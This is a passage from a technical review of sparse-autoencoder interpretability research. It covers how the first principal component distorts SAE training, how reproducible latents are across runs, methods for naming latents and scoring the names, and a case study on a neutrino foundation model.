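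The information about the text also seems to be in the variance outside PC1. Delisle and Tan trained linear probes for four text classification tasks. On GPT-2 small, average accuracy was 80% both with the full activations and with PC1 removed. With PC1 alone it was 38%, little better than guessing.

The SAEs did learn something useful outside PC1. In GPT-2 small, the SAE with 64 active latents left 14% of the variance outside PC1 unexplained. By comparison, 64 further principal components left 54%, and a PCA that picked the best 64 components for each token left 36%.

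### Different latents in every run

PC1 also distorts the list of latents that appear most important. Delisle and Tan trained TopK SAEs with 64 active latents, using several seeds per model. They ranked latents by how much the model's loss rose when they set each one to zero in the reconstruction. They counted a latent as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one from another run. In GPT-2 small, 47% of all latents were shared, but only 5.5% of the 50 most important were.

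An SAE can rebuild a single direction in many ways, so different runs can learn different features. Let PC1 be the first of three axes and take the input (10, 0, 0). One run might learn the directions (0.5, 0.87, 0) and (0.5, −0.87, 0). With both latents at 10, the second coordinates cancel and the reconstruction is perfect. Another run might learn (0.5, 0, 0.87) and (0.5, 0, −0.87), which work equally well. Yet any latent from the first run has a cosine similarity of only 0.25 with any from the second. TopK doesn't penalise large latent activations, so training doesn't favour one solution over another.

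Delisle and Tan call such partly aligned latents "tiles". Each dictionary had 38 to 106 tiles, about 1% of its live latents, and different runs shared at most 2.6% of these tiles. On tokens with massive activations in GPT-2 small, about 63 of the 64 active latents were at least slightly aligned with PC1, which left almost no capacity to represent anything else about those tokens.

Tiles look important because removing one breaks the cancellation. In the example, setting the first latent to zero leaves (5, −8.7, 0), which has a large error along an axis where the input was zero. To check this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 latent that is perpendicular to PC1. In four of the affected models, this did 88–100% as much damage as removing the whole latent. A latent can therefore rank near the top without representing any concept that the model depends on.

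Part of the effect comes from replacing activations with zero. When Delisle and Tan instead replaced a latent's non-zero activations with others drawn from the same latent, 83% of GPT-2's top 50 were shared. In Pythia-1.4B, only 27.5% were shared, so the choice of replacement doesn't explain the whole effect.

### Why an L1 penalty helps

In the example, the two tiles have a total activation of 20, whereas a single latent pointing along PC1 would need only 10. More generally, when decoder directions have length 1, the sum of the latent activations is at least the length of the vector they produce. The two are equal only if every active direction points along that vector. An L1 penalty therefore favours latents aligned with PC1, even when the reconstructions are equally good.

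Delisle and Tan tested this by adding an L1 penalty to TopK training on GPT-2 small. At a penalty strength of 0.3, top-50 sharing rose from 6.4% to 94.9%. Mean L0 fell only from 64.0 to 63.5, and FVU outside PC1 stayed at about 14%.

Under this explanation, the penalty should have replaced the tiles with a few well-aligned latents, but the number of partly aligned latents rose from 65 to 1,307 per dictionary. They still made up 73% of the top 50, but 72% of them were now shared between runs, up from 3%. In a separate experiment with ten seeds, the same nominal strength of 0.3 switched off almost every latent, leaving a mean L0 of 0.05. The two experiments may have scaled the loss differently, so 0.3 isn't a value to copy.

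They also compared five training objectives. The table gives the percentage of the top 50 latents that were shared between runs:

| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6 | 33 | 32 | 47 | 97 |
| GPT-2 small | 5.5 | 17.5 | 11.5 | 11 | 100 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56 | 62 | 61 | 99 | 97 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10 | 14 | 12 | 86 | 98.5 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 10 | 18 | 26 | 15 | 97 |
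| Pythia-160M | 9 | 9.5 | 14.5 | 87 | 96.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 80.5 | 72.5 | 76 | 79 | 97 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90 | 90 | 75 | 63 | 95 |

ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty reached 95–100% sharing in every model. Their mean L0 varied from 49 to 74, but repeating the comparison with mean L0 between 58 and 63 gave almost the same result. The gated SAE results are less stable. On Pythia-6.9B, raising the gate penalty from 7 to 8 increased sharing from 15% to 77%.

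Gated SAEs avoid shrinkage by not penalising a latent's strength, but this can also mean that training doesn't favour one reconstruction of PC1 over another. In GPT-2 small, adding a penalty on strength raised sharing from 11% to 98%.

This is an advantage of L1, but it doesn't settle which objective is best. Delisle and Tan give no reconstruction scores for the ReLU SAEs, and in other studies L1 SAEs reconstructed worse at a given mean L0. L1 also doesn't correct R², which weights directions by their variance under any training objective.

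### Removing PC1 before training

Delisle and Tan's main remedy leaves PC1 to a separate calculation:

1. Subtract the training mean and find PC1.
2. Remove each activation's component along PC1.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. Add the PC1 component and the mean back to the SAE's output before passing it to the model.

The last step is essential. When they replaced the PC1 component with its average in Qwen-2.5-7B, the model's loss rose from 2.6 to 8.4.

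In the models where the most important latents had been less reproducible than the rest, removing PC1 raised top-50 sharing from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction improved most in Qwen-2.5-7B, where FVU outside PC1 fell by 33.9% and the damage from inserting the reconstructions into the model fell by 44%. In the other models, FVU outside PC1 fell by only 0.8–4.9% and the damage by about 11% or less. Average accuracy when classifying from 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point in every model.

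Researchers with an existing SAE can get much of the benefit without retraining by removing from the importance ranking every latent whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 is at least 0.01. After this filtering, 77.5–96% of the top 50 latents were shared. In one test, Delisle and Tan tried to switch Pythia-1.4B between "is" and "are" by editing five latents from the top 50. The edits worked in 0% of cases with the original ranking, 32% with the filtered ranking and 37.5% with an SAE trained without PC1.

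### The other remedies

They also used TopK SAEs to compare ways of preparing the activations, and converted every reconstruction back to the original units. The table gives FVU outside PC1 on all tokens. The SAEs had 64 active latents, except those trained without PC1, which had 63 to make up for the separate PC1 value.

| Preparation | GPT-2 small | Pythia-1.4B | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
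| Centring only | 0.137 | 0.221 | 0.323 | 0.198 |
| PC1 removed | 0.134 | 0.219 | 0.202 | 0.195 |
| Normalised per token | 0.138 | 0.222 | 0.474 | 0.195 |
| Whitened | 0.134 | 0.218 | 0.196 | 0.200 |
| Extreme norms filtered out | 76.9 | 1.85 | 253 | 24.3 |

The filtered SAEs were trained without tokens whose activation vectors were more than ten times as long as the median, and they failed badly on such tokens afterward. On the remaining tokens, they did about as well as SAEs trained without PC1 in three of the models but worse than ordinary SAEs in Qwen. Filtering is therefore reasonable only if the researcher also leaves extreme tokens out of the evaluation and passes them to the model unchanged. *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens* (2026) instead trains a separate SAE on the longest 2.37% of patch vectors in an image model.

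Per-token normalisation didn't improve reconstruction in the original units, except slightly in Gemma, but it can make the reported score better reflect reconstruction outside PC1. For one of Gao and colleagues' GPT-2 SAEs, FVU outside PC1 was 10.9 times the total FVU in the original units, but only 1.03 times in the normalised units.

Whitening worked about as well as removing PC1 in the directions outside PC1. But in Qwen, whitening increased the total error to 2.4 times that of the ordinary SAE, while removing PC1 reduced it.

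Delisle and Tan did not test per-coordinate standardisation. Their "coordinate normalisation" is the per-token method in the table, much like the one Gao and colleagues used.

Standardisation should help. If 1% of tokens share the same extreme value in a coordinate and the others are near zero, that value becomes about 10 after standardisation, however large it was. If only three of 768 coordinates are affected, they account for 0.4% of the standardised variance. But one direction could still dominate if the extreme tokens also differ from the others in many ordinary coordinates.

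*All Bark and No Bite* (Timkey and van Schijndel, 2021) provides the closest direct evidence, though it doesn't involve SAEs. It found that one to three coordinates often dominated the similarity between activations, and that standardisation corrected this. Recalculating PC1's share of the variance after standardising shows whether one direction still dominates.

### How far the findings extend

The detailed results come from one study with mostly small dictionaries, four times as wide as the activation. The SAEs trained on only five million tokens of Wikipedia text, reusing each about 16 times. Doubling the dictionary size in GPT-2 small left the number of tiles at about 64, but the doubled dictionary is still far smaller than those of the largest published SAEs.

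The short passages probably made PC1 more dominant than it would be in longer ones. Delisle and Tan cut each text entry at 128 tokens, and massive activations often occur near the start of a passage. When they evaluated a public SAE for Pythia-160M, PC1's share was 88% with 128-token passages but 33% with 2,049-token ones. The ratio of FVU outside PC1 to total FVU fell from 8 to 1.5.

Many public SAEs are also less affected, because their developers excluded special tokens or normalised the activations. The typical ratio was 1.02–1.05 for Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs, and 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2.

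Naihin and Stambler (2026), in *Size Doesn't Matter*, give independent evidence, at a larger scale, that long vectors distort SAEs. They trained BatchTopK SAEs with 65,536 latents on 500 million tokens from Qwen3-8B. The ordinary SAE explained 77% of the variance overall, but on the longest quarter of the vectors its reconstructions were 9.5 times as long as the inputs. When they changed the encoder to respond mainly to a vector's direction and much less to its length, the variance explained stayed the same, but classification accuracy from the best single latent rose from 67% to 81%. They didn't measure PC1, so their results support the general concern about extreme vectors more than the specific account of tiles.

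### Reporting R-squared for a middle layer

A reader can interpret R² for a middle layer if the researcher reports the following:

- **The data.** Give the passage length, the scaling and any excluded tokens, and say whether the score is in original or scaled units.
- **PC1's share of the variance.** Find PC1 on the training activations and measure its share on the test activations, after any scaling or filtering.
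- **R² with and without PC1.** Report both for the same test tokens, along with mean L0.
- **A PCA baseline outside PC1.** Use as many further components as the SAE has active latents.
- **Extreme tokens.** Report their error separately, since an average can hide a complete failure on 1% of tokens.
- **The rise in the model's loss.** Insert the reconstructions in original units, and say what happened to any excluded tokens.

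When a paper reports only R², readers can still use PC1's share of the variance, w, to bound the FVU outside PC1, which is at most (1 − R²)/(1 − w). With Sharma's R² of 0.9978, for example, the SAE missed at most 0.3% of the variance outside PC1 if PC1 held 30% of the total, but could have missed up to 7% if PC1 held 97%.

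## Naming the latents and testing the names

A researcher can't tell what latent 640 responds to by looking at its weights, so they have to work it out from the inputs that activate it. Suppose the researcher names it "French". The latent correlates with French if it is more active on French text than on other text. It is specific to French if it responds to French itself rather than only to something that often accompanies it, such as accented letters. The model uses the latent if changing it changes what the model does with French text. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others, and most naming methods test only for correlation.

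### Reading strong and weak examples

The usual first step in naming a latent is to run the model on a large amount of data and look at the inputs that activate the latent most strongly. Sometimes this is enough to rule out a simple name. Filus and Pokuciński looked at the nine images that most strongly activated individual latents in an SAE for the image model DINOv3. For one latent, the nine images were a mixture of animals, textures, boats and food.

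When the top examples have something in common, the researcher checks whether weaker activations share it, for instance by ranking the activations by strength and reading the same number of examples from each tenth. A latent that is active on one token in 1,000 has about 10,000 activations in 10 million tokens, so the top 20 are only 0.2% of them. Those 20 might all be French contracts, while the weaker activations include English contracts, French recipes and text with no obvious pattern. "French legal text" would then be a poor description of the latent, even though it fits the top 20.

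It also helps to look for inputs that should activate the latent but don't. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025) describes a latent that is most active on the English phrase "living room" and does not activate on French, so it seems to track the phrase more than the room.

### Automatic descriptions

Nobody can read examples for a million latents, so researchers have language models describe them, as Cunningham and colleagues did with GPT-4. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open pipeline for this and tried it on SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They recorded the latents' activations on 10 million tokens of text. For each latent, they gave Llama 3.1 70B 40 passages of 32 tokens, with the activating tokens marked and their activation strengths listed, and asked for a short description. For a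 latent active on phrases such as "circle back" and "forced to retreat", the description began "Prepositions and verbs denoting directional movement or change". The researchers put the cost at $200 per million latents.

Descriptions based only on the passages that activated a latent most strongly were concise and specific, but they predicted weaker activations poorly. Descriptions based on passages from the whole activation range covered more of the latent's behaviour but were sometimes too broad to be useful. Both kinds were least accurate for the weakest activations, but accuracy fell further for descriptions based on the top examples. Scoring descriptions only on strong activations misses this drop.

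The describing model is probably not the only reason descriptions of SAE latents are less accurate at weak activations. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) used the same pipeline on transcoders, which resemble SAEs but learn to predict a layer's output from its input. Descriptions of transcoder latents stayed more accurate at weak activations than those of SAE latents, which suggests that the weak activations of SAE latents are themselves less consistent.

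Some latents get no usable description. In the larger Gemma SAE, 15% of latents never activated on Paulo and colleagues' 10 million tokens when they cut the text into 256-token passages. With 1,024-token passages, the length used to train the SAE, only 5% never activated. A 32-token excerpt is also too short to reveal a feature that depends on text from a page earlier.

Others have changed how the names are produced. Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, replaced free text with a structured description language because free text can be vague and inconsistent. Their descriptions were about as accurate as free text and more concise. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando (2026), in *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents*, had an agent propose several competing explanations and write prompts to test them. They report better explanations than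 a single attempt gives. This method comes closer to testing specificity. For example, prompts in French without accents and Spanish with them would help show whether a latent responds to French or to accented letters.

Latents in some image models can be named without looking at examples. CLIP represents images and captions in the same space, so directions found in its image vectors can be compared with words. In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) trained an L1 SAE on CLIP's image vectors and named each latent with whichever of 20,000 common English words had the text vector with the highest cosine similarity to the latent's decoder direction. This always produces a name, even when no word fits. In a user study, people found a latent's top images less consistent when its similarity to the chosen word was lower, so a low similarity is a reason to doubt the name.

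### Scoring a description

Cunningham and colleagues scored each description by having a second language model predict the latent's activity from it, a method known as simulation. Paulo and colleagues compared it with several cheaper methods, including detection and fuzzing:

| Score | What the scoring model does | Cost per 100,000 latents | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the activation at every token | $3,600 | 0.60 |
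| Detection | Picks out the passages that activate the latent | $588 | 0.59 |
| Fuzzing | Judges whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it | $676 | 0.69 |

The costs are for 100 passages per latent with Llama 3.1 70B as the scoring model, and the human ratings cover 81 descriptions.

How well such a score measures specificity depends on which non-activating passages are used. Suppose a latent responds to "bank" only in financial text, and its description is "the word bank". Random passages rarely contain the word, so the description will correctly rule out nearly all of them. The description is too broad, but only passages about river banks would reveal this. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge that choosing non-activating passages needs more work.

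Random passages also make a high score easy to get. Karvonen and colleagues test each latent on 14 passages, of which 10 are random, 2 have the highest activations, and 2 are drawn with a probability that rises with activation. If none of the random passages activates the latent, a scoring model that always answers "no" is right on 10 of 14, or 0.71. The average of 0.839 that Chanin measured for one public SAE looks less impressive against that baseline.

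Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, found a more serious version of this problem on Neuronpedia, a public website with descriptions and scores for SAE latents. For 500 latents of a GPT-2 small SAE, nearly all the activating passages had the strongest activation exactly in the middle. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle token was marked, without reading the description, had an accuracy of 97.9%. The language models that did read the descriptions averaged 83.8%. (Both figures give equal weight to activating and non-activating passages.)

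Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the scoring program. If the marks in non-activating passages were placed at random instead, the rule would score 88.0% and would no longer be clearly better than the language models. A rule that only counted the marks, ignoring their positions, scored 96.9%. The language models showed little sign of using the middle-token shortcut, but very few passages could have revealed it. Still, a score of 83.8% is weak evidence for a description when a rule that ignores the description does better.

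Chen also found that the current version of Paulo and colleagues' program tested each description on 50 activating passages, including 10 it had already shown to the model that wrote the description. Those 10 don't test whether the description holds for new inputs.

One control is to give the scoring model descriptions that belong to other latents. Chen did this with passages cut at random positions, which removed the middle-token shortcut. A commercial model's simulated activations had a correlation of 0.331 with the real ones with the right descriptions and 0.013 with the wrong ones. The descriptions were therefore informative, though much of the usual score may not measure how informative they are.

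Scores for individual latents are also unstable. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) repeated the scoring for SAEs on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B while varying the text collection, the sample of activating passages, the describing model and the wording of the description. When they changed only the sample of passages, the ten best latents by simulation or detection score overlapped with the previous ten about as little as a random ten would. Average scores changed much less. Together, the four factors they varied affected the scores more than the SAE's design did.

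Rewording a description badly affected only one of the three scores, fuzzing, even though fuzzing had agreed best with Paulo and colleagues' human raters. Researchers who want a shortlist of well-described latents should therefore use more than one scoring method and several samples.

Researchers can also test whether a latent is interpretable without writing a description of it. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) gives a language model five passages, one of which does not activate the latent, and asks it to find the odd one out. Random guessing would succeed 20% of the time. The paper repeats the test for each tenth of the activation range to show whether passages that activate the latent weakly still have something in common.

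All of these scores concern correlation between a latent and its input. Paulo and colleagues also scored descriptions of how intervening on a latent changes the model's output. One Gemma latent had a detection score of only 0.6, but activating it made the model write words connected with reputation. Latents that scored badly on fuzzing tended to do slightly better on this intervention test. A low score can therefore mean that the researcher looked for a pattern in the input when it was in the output. However, forcing a latent to activate shows what it can do to the model, which may differ from what it does in normal use.

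### Matching latents to labels

A researcher who has labelled data can name latents more directly by training the SAE and then measuring how well each latent's activity matches each label. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* did this for a large set of classification tasks and inspected the latents that best predicted the labels. Some of these latents had wrong automatic descriptions, and others seemed unrelated to the meaning of the task they predicted.

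Spurious matches are likely partly because the search makes so many comparisons. With 4,096 latents and 50 labels, there are 204,800 pairs to test. If no latent were related to any label, about 1% of the pairs, or 2,048, would still have a p-value below 0.01. If 5,000 pairs pass in a real search, up to about 41% of them could be chance matches.

The Bonferroni correction divides the threshold by the number of tests, which gives about 0.00000005 here. This keeps the probability of even one false match below 1%, but also discards real but weak matches. In exploratory work, researchers often prefer to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false matches among those they report.

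Neither correction shows that a latent is specific to the concept it is named for. With a million independent inputs, a correlation of 0.01 is ten standard errors from zero and easily passes the Bonferroni threshold, although the latent explains only 0.01% of the variance in the label. A latent for accented letters would pass a test for French by a much wider margin, because accented letters really are correlated with French.

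### The knockoff method

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, controlled the false discovery rate with knockoffs, a method from statistics. A knockoff is an artificial copy of a latent's activations. It has the same correlations with the other latents as the original does, but the researcher generates it without using the labels. The test then works as follows:

1. Train one classifier on all the latents and all their knockoffs. Enkhbayar used logistic regression with an L1 penalty.
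2. For each latent, subtract the absolute weight of its knockoff from its own absolute weight. Call the result W.
3. Choose the smallest threshold t for which (1 + the number of latents with W ≤ −t) / (the number with W ≥ t) is at most the target rate.
4. Report the latents with W ≥ t.

If a latent adds no information about the label beyond what the other latents provide, it is no more useful to the classifier than its knockoff, so W is equally likely to be positive or negative. The number of strongly negative W values therefore estimates how many of the strongly positive ones are due to chance.

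Enkhbayar applied this to an SAE with 32,768 latents at layer 3 of Pythia-70M, using 4,096 film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. The test covered the 512 latents with the highest average activation. At a target rate of 10%, the threshold was 0.158 and 129 latents passed. By the formula, at most 11 latents could have had a W of −0.158 or below, since 12/129 is just under 10% and 13/129 is just over.

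Enkhbayar concludes that about a quarter of the 512 latents carry information about sentiment and the rest don't. The claim about the rest doesn't follow, because a latent can fail the test when there is too little data to detect its effect or when another latent carries the same information. Enkhbayar also interprets the most negative values of W as a sign of misleading latents, but the method relies on chance producing such values.

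The guarantee is doubtful here. It requires knockoffs that follow the distribution of the real activations, and Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian distribution, which fits SAE activations poorly because they are never negative and often exactly zero. The 10% is also an average over repetitions of the procedure, so the share of false matches among these 129 could be higher.

The test also covered only the 512 most active latents, which are 1.6% of the dictionary, and choosing them this way favours dense latents. Seven of the ten latents with the highest W were active on more than half of the sentences, so they are unlikely to have simple names. The reported accuracy of 77.4% was measured on the training sentences. Even a perfect knockoff test would show only that a latent is associated with the label. A latent for the word "not" might pass because negative reviews contain that word more often.

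### Naming latents in a neutrino model

Physics is a better setting for testing names because researchers can measure many properties of an input exactly. *Finding and using interpretable latents in a neutrino foundation model* (Bonnet-Guerrini, Ioannou-Nikolaides and colleagues, 2026) studies PolarBERT, an eight-block transformer that estimates the direction of neutrinos. Its data come from simulations of IceCube, a detector in the Antarctic ice that records pulses of light. After the last block, PolarBERT summarises each event in a vector of 256 numbers, and a small output network called the direction head computes the direction from that vector alone.

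The team divided a million simulated events into five separate sets:

| Purpose | Share of events |
|---|---|
| Training the SAE | 75% |
| Choosing the dictionary | 10% |
| Finding candidate names | 7% |
| Testing the names | 6% |
| Testing whether the output networks use the latents | 2% |

They standardised the vectors and trained BatchTopK SAEs on them. Their main dictionary came from the final block, so the study does not test an L1 SAE on a middle layer. They compared several dictionary sizes and sparsity levels on reconstruction and related measures, without using physical labels, and chose 1,024 latents with an average of 16 active per event.

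This SAE had an R² of 0.994 and no dead latents. Giving the direction head the reconstructions instead of the original vectors moved its predicted directions by 0.65° on average. Replacing every vector with the average vector moved them by 56°. The SAE had therefore kept nearly all the information that the direction head used.

To name the latents, the team looked for ones that separated events of different quality. IceCube marks a pulse as auxiliary if it was not fully digitised, and such pulses are more likely to be noise. The team called an event clean if auxiliary pulses made up less than 5% of its pulses and less than 5% of its total charge, which measures the amount of light. They scored each latent by AUROC, the probability that it is more active on a random event from a given class than on a random event from outside it. Ties count as half, and a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

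A main candidate needed an AUROC of at least 0.75 on the set used to find names. The team then tested it on the next set without changing anything. To test specificity, they compared only events with similar pulse count, total charge, number of non-auxiliary pulses and true direction. Events full of auxiliary pulses also tend to be dimmer, so without this matching, a latent for brightness could look like one for cleanliness.

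| Latent | Proposed name | AUROC on new events | After matching similar events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 640 | Bright, clean events | 0.911 | 0.787 |
| 1006 | Clean events | 0.694 | 0.837 |
| 195 | Auxiliary activity | 0.840 | 0.854 |
| 973 | High charge | 0.532 | 0.516 |

Latents 640 and 195 passed. The team kept 1006 as a secondary result because it passed the matching test, even though its original score was below 0.75. They first considered 640 as a latent for clean events, but it also separated bright clean events from dim clean ones with an AUROC of 0.821, so they narrowed the name. For latent 195, they couldn't match events by number of non-auxiliary pulses because the two classes hardly overlapped on that count, so the evidence that this latent is specific is weaker.

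Latent 946 shows how reading only the top examples can mislead. Clean events were 15 times as common among its strongest 1% of activations as in the sample overall, so someone who read only those examples would have named it "clean events" with some confidence. But its AUROC was only 0.601, and fell to 0.510 after matching.

However, the required AUROC of 0.75 excludes narrow latents. A latent that is active on a share f of the class and never outside it has an AUROC of (1 + f)/2, so it must be active on at least half the class to qualify. A latent that precisely identified one rare kind of clean event would therefore fail.

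The team repeated the analysis on SAEs from four seeds. A latent like 640 appeared in all four and passed every control in three, but the auxiliary latent passed every control only in the original SAE. They also added artificial auxiliary pulses to the events, which raised the activation of latent 195 and lowered that of 640, as expected from their names.

The choice of layer strongly affected what could be named. No latent in the final block qualified as a measure of depth in the detector, and the best candidate had an AUROC of 0.598. In an SAE trained on the second block, one latent reached 0.986.

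### Whether the model used the named latents

After naming a few latents, the team set each one to zero and measured how the direction head's error changed. For comparison, they also zeroed other latents that were active about as often. Zeroing latent 640 increased the error by 0.034°, compared with 0.024° for its comparison latents.

Removing one latent might have made no difference because the information was spread over many, so the team also removed all 194 latents whose activity fell as the share of auxiliary pulses rose. The error still barely changed. Giving noisy events the activations typical of clean ones had no effect either. In one of the four seeds, removing the larger group changed the output by about 10°, which the team traced to a latent that was important for reconstruction but had not qualified as a measure of cleanliness.

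The direction head depended heavily on latent 973, which had failed the naming test. Setting it to zero raised the error by 15.0° on bright clean events and 10.9° on dim ones. Raising its activation also increased the error, so the direction head wasn't using it as a simple measure of brightness. If the team had looked only for latents with names, they would have missed the one that affected the output most.

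They then trained a second output network on the same 256 numbers. This uncertainty head predicts how large the direction error will be, on a logarithmic scale. The same latents now had clear effects:

| Latents set to zero | Change in direction error | Change in predicted log error |
|---|---|---|
| 640 | +0.03° | +0.31 |
| 195 | 0.00° | −0.06 |
| 194 latents linked to clean events | −0.02° | +0.78 |
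| 135 latents linked to auxiliary activity | −0.01° | −0.09 |

A change of +0.31 multiplies one plus the predicted error in degrees by e^0.31, or about 1.36. In all four seeds, the effect of latent 640 had the same sign and was much larger than the effects of the comparison latents. The effect of latent 195 met the team's criteria only in the original SAE.

This is good evidence that whether a network uses a latent depends on which output it is computing. It also makes the direction head's result more credible, since the same interventions could clearly affect another network. But the experiment covers only what happens after the final block. PolarBERT's earlier blocks may have already used information about brightness or noise to compute the direction, so the direction head would not have to use it again.

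### The same data with PCA and probes

PCA also found the difference between clean and noisy events without labels, in its tenth component. The team compared that component with the best SAE latents on new events:

| Task | PCA component, AUROC | SAE latent, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Clean events | 0.846 | 0.911 (latent 640) |
| Auxiliary activity | 0.847 | 0.840 (latent 195) |
| High charge | 0.848 | 0.532 (latent 973) |

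The SAE was better than PCA for clean events, about equal for auxiliary activity and much worse for high charge. Its main advantage was having separate latents for clean and noisy events, where PCA had a single direction running from one to the other. For this property, at least, PCA would have found most of the same structure, and it is a far simpler method.

Linear probes, which can combine all 256 numbers, recovered much more. A probe that separated the events with the largest direction errors from those with the smallest reached an AUROC of 0.925, while no single latent passed the tests for this task. The SAE reconstructed the vector almost perfectly but did not put this information into one latent.

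The team measured how widely such information was spread across the latents by using limited numbers of them to predict properties of an event's shape. For the duration of the light signal, the best single latent gave an R² of 0.36, all the latents together gave 0.78, and it took 32 latents to reach 90% of the full score. For how closely the pulses followed a straight line, the best single latent gave 0.12, all of them gave 0.53, and it took 128 to reach 90% of the full score. A search that tests latents one at a time would probably miss a property like this, even though the dictionary as a whole represents it.

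## Whether the features belong to the model or to the training run

In the neutrino study, the latent for auxiliary activity passed every control in only one of four training runs. A latent that appears in one run but not the next might be a real feature that the second run missed, or an accident of the random initialization. Researchers can't tell which from one SAE, so they train several on the same activations and compare the dictionaries.

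### Matching latents between runs

In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs on the output of the sixth MLP layer of Pythia-160M. Both had 32,768 latents and were trained on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the seed for the initial weights differed.

Latent 12 in one run need not correspond to latent 12 in the other, so Paulo and Belrose used the Hungarian algorithm to find the one-to-one pairing with the highest average cosine similarity. They did this once for the encoder weights and once for the decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if it had the same partner in both pairings, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. The two SAEs shared only 42% of their latents. SAEs with about 131,000 latents on an MLP layer of Llama 3 8B shared 30%.

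Even the lower figure is too high to be explained by chance. Pythia-160M's MLP outputs have 768 coordinates, and if we compare one random direction in that space with 32,768 others, the closest will typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.15. So the runs agree far more than random dictionaries would, but far less than they should if each had recovered a single true list of features.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs. About 35% of the latents in a typical run had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of reappearing in each new run, only about 1% would be missing from all eight. Latents must therefore differ greatly in how reproducible they are.

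Latents that appeared in both runs had better automatic descriptions on average, but some that appeared in only one also had very good descriptions. One run had a latent for abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, with a detection score of 0.865. The latent matched with it in the other run had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and responded to characters inside longer words. A researcher who trained only the second SAE might have concluded that the model had no feature for these country names.

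Overlap fell with more latents or more active latents per input, and it rose with longer training. On GPT-2, ReLU and gated SAEs trained with an L1 penalty overlapped more than TopK SAEs. This agrees with an earlier paper on L1 SAEs, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024), which reported that its training runs were robust to a change of seed, though it compared only two seeds. Delisle and Tan's account of PC1 gives one reason why an L1 penalty would increase overlap.

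Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE usefully divides up the activations but does not give a complete and universal list of the features the model uses. They attribute the differences between training runs to the many local minima of the training loss.

### Unstable latents in stable subspaces

In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) measured how reproducible each latent was. They trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, each with 16,384 latents, 64 of them active at a time. For each latent in one run, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a latent whose decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its own.

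On average, a latent reappeared in about 75% of the runs, but few were close to that figure. Many reappeared in almost every run, and a smaller group reappeared in almost none. The average is well above the 47% sharing that Delisle and Tan found in GPT-2 small. They trained on only five million tokens, so undertraining may explain part of the difference.

Gerasimov and colleagues called a latent stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The two groups responded to different kinds of things:

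| | Stable latents | Unstable latents |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of tokens on which a latent is active | 0.44% | 0.18% |
| Descriptions containing the word "substring" | 11.3% | 38.9% |
| Descriptions containing the word "phrase" | 32.0% | 4.1% |

GPT-5 could tell from the descriptions alone which latents were stable, with 88% accuracy.

Gerasimov and colleagues also compared switching off a number of stable latents with switching off four times as many unstable ones, to make up for the unstable latents' weaker and rarer activity. Switching off the stable latents did much more damage, on average, to both the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions. This is reassuring for anyone who wants to know what the model mostly does, but less so for someone looking for a rare but important feature, which would hardly affect either average.

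Unstable latents might be noise, but they might also be different descriptions of the same thing. Suppose the model uses a three-dimensional region of its activation space, and the data spread out evenly in it, with no preferred axes. One SAE might learn latents along the coordinate axes. Another might learn these three directions:

(2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3)

The second SAE's three directions have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another, so they describe the region just as well as the first SAE's. (Latents can't be negative, so each SAE would also need the three opposite directions.) But the highest cosine similarity between any latent in the first SAE and any in the second is 2/3, which is below 0.7, so the comparison would count every latent as unstable even though both SAEs had found exactly the same region.

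Gerasimov and colleagues found evidence for this in GPT-2, where the directions of the unstable latents were concentrated in fewer dimensions. Their effective rank, a measure of how many dimensions a set of vectors really uses, was 59–65% of the stream's dimensions, compared with 80–81% for stable latents. The main directions among one run's unstable latents also accounted well for those of other runs.

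Some of that overlap is inevitable, because a random direction has on average 60% of its squared length inside any subspace with 60% of the dimensions. In a more convincing second test, Gerasimov and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify unstable latents from their decoder directions alone. The classifier worked about equally well on runs it had not seen, with an F1 score (which balances missed cases against false alarms) of about 0.73 for latents that never reappeared. Different runs therefore put their unstable latents in similar places. In artificial data with features confined to a few dimensions, SAEs likewise recovered the subspace but not the individual features.

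Part of the answer may be that the model determines the subspace but the choice of axes within it depends on the autoencoder's training run. A researcher could then trust a claim that the model represents something in a region without trusting the name given to any one latent there.

To build a more reproducible dictionary, Gerasimov and colleagues pooled the latents from several runs, removed near-duplicates and initialized a new SAE with the 16,384 that reappeared most often. After brief further training, it explained nearly as much variance as an ordinary SAE. However, this training moved some latents towards less reproducible directions, which suggests that those directions are useful for reconstruction.

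### Splitting and absorption

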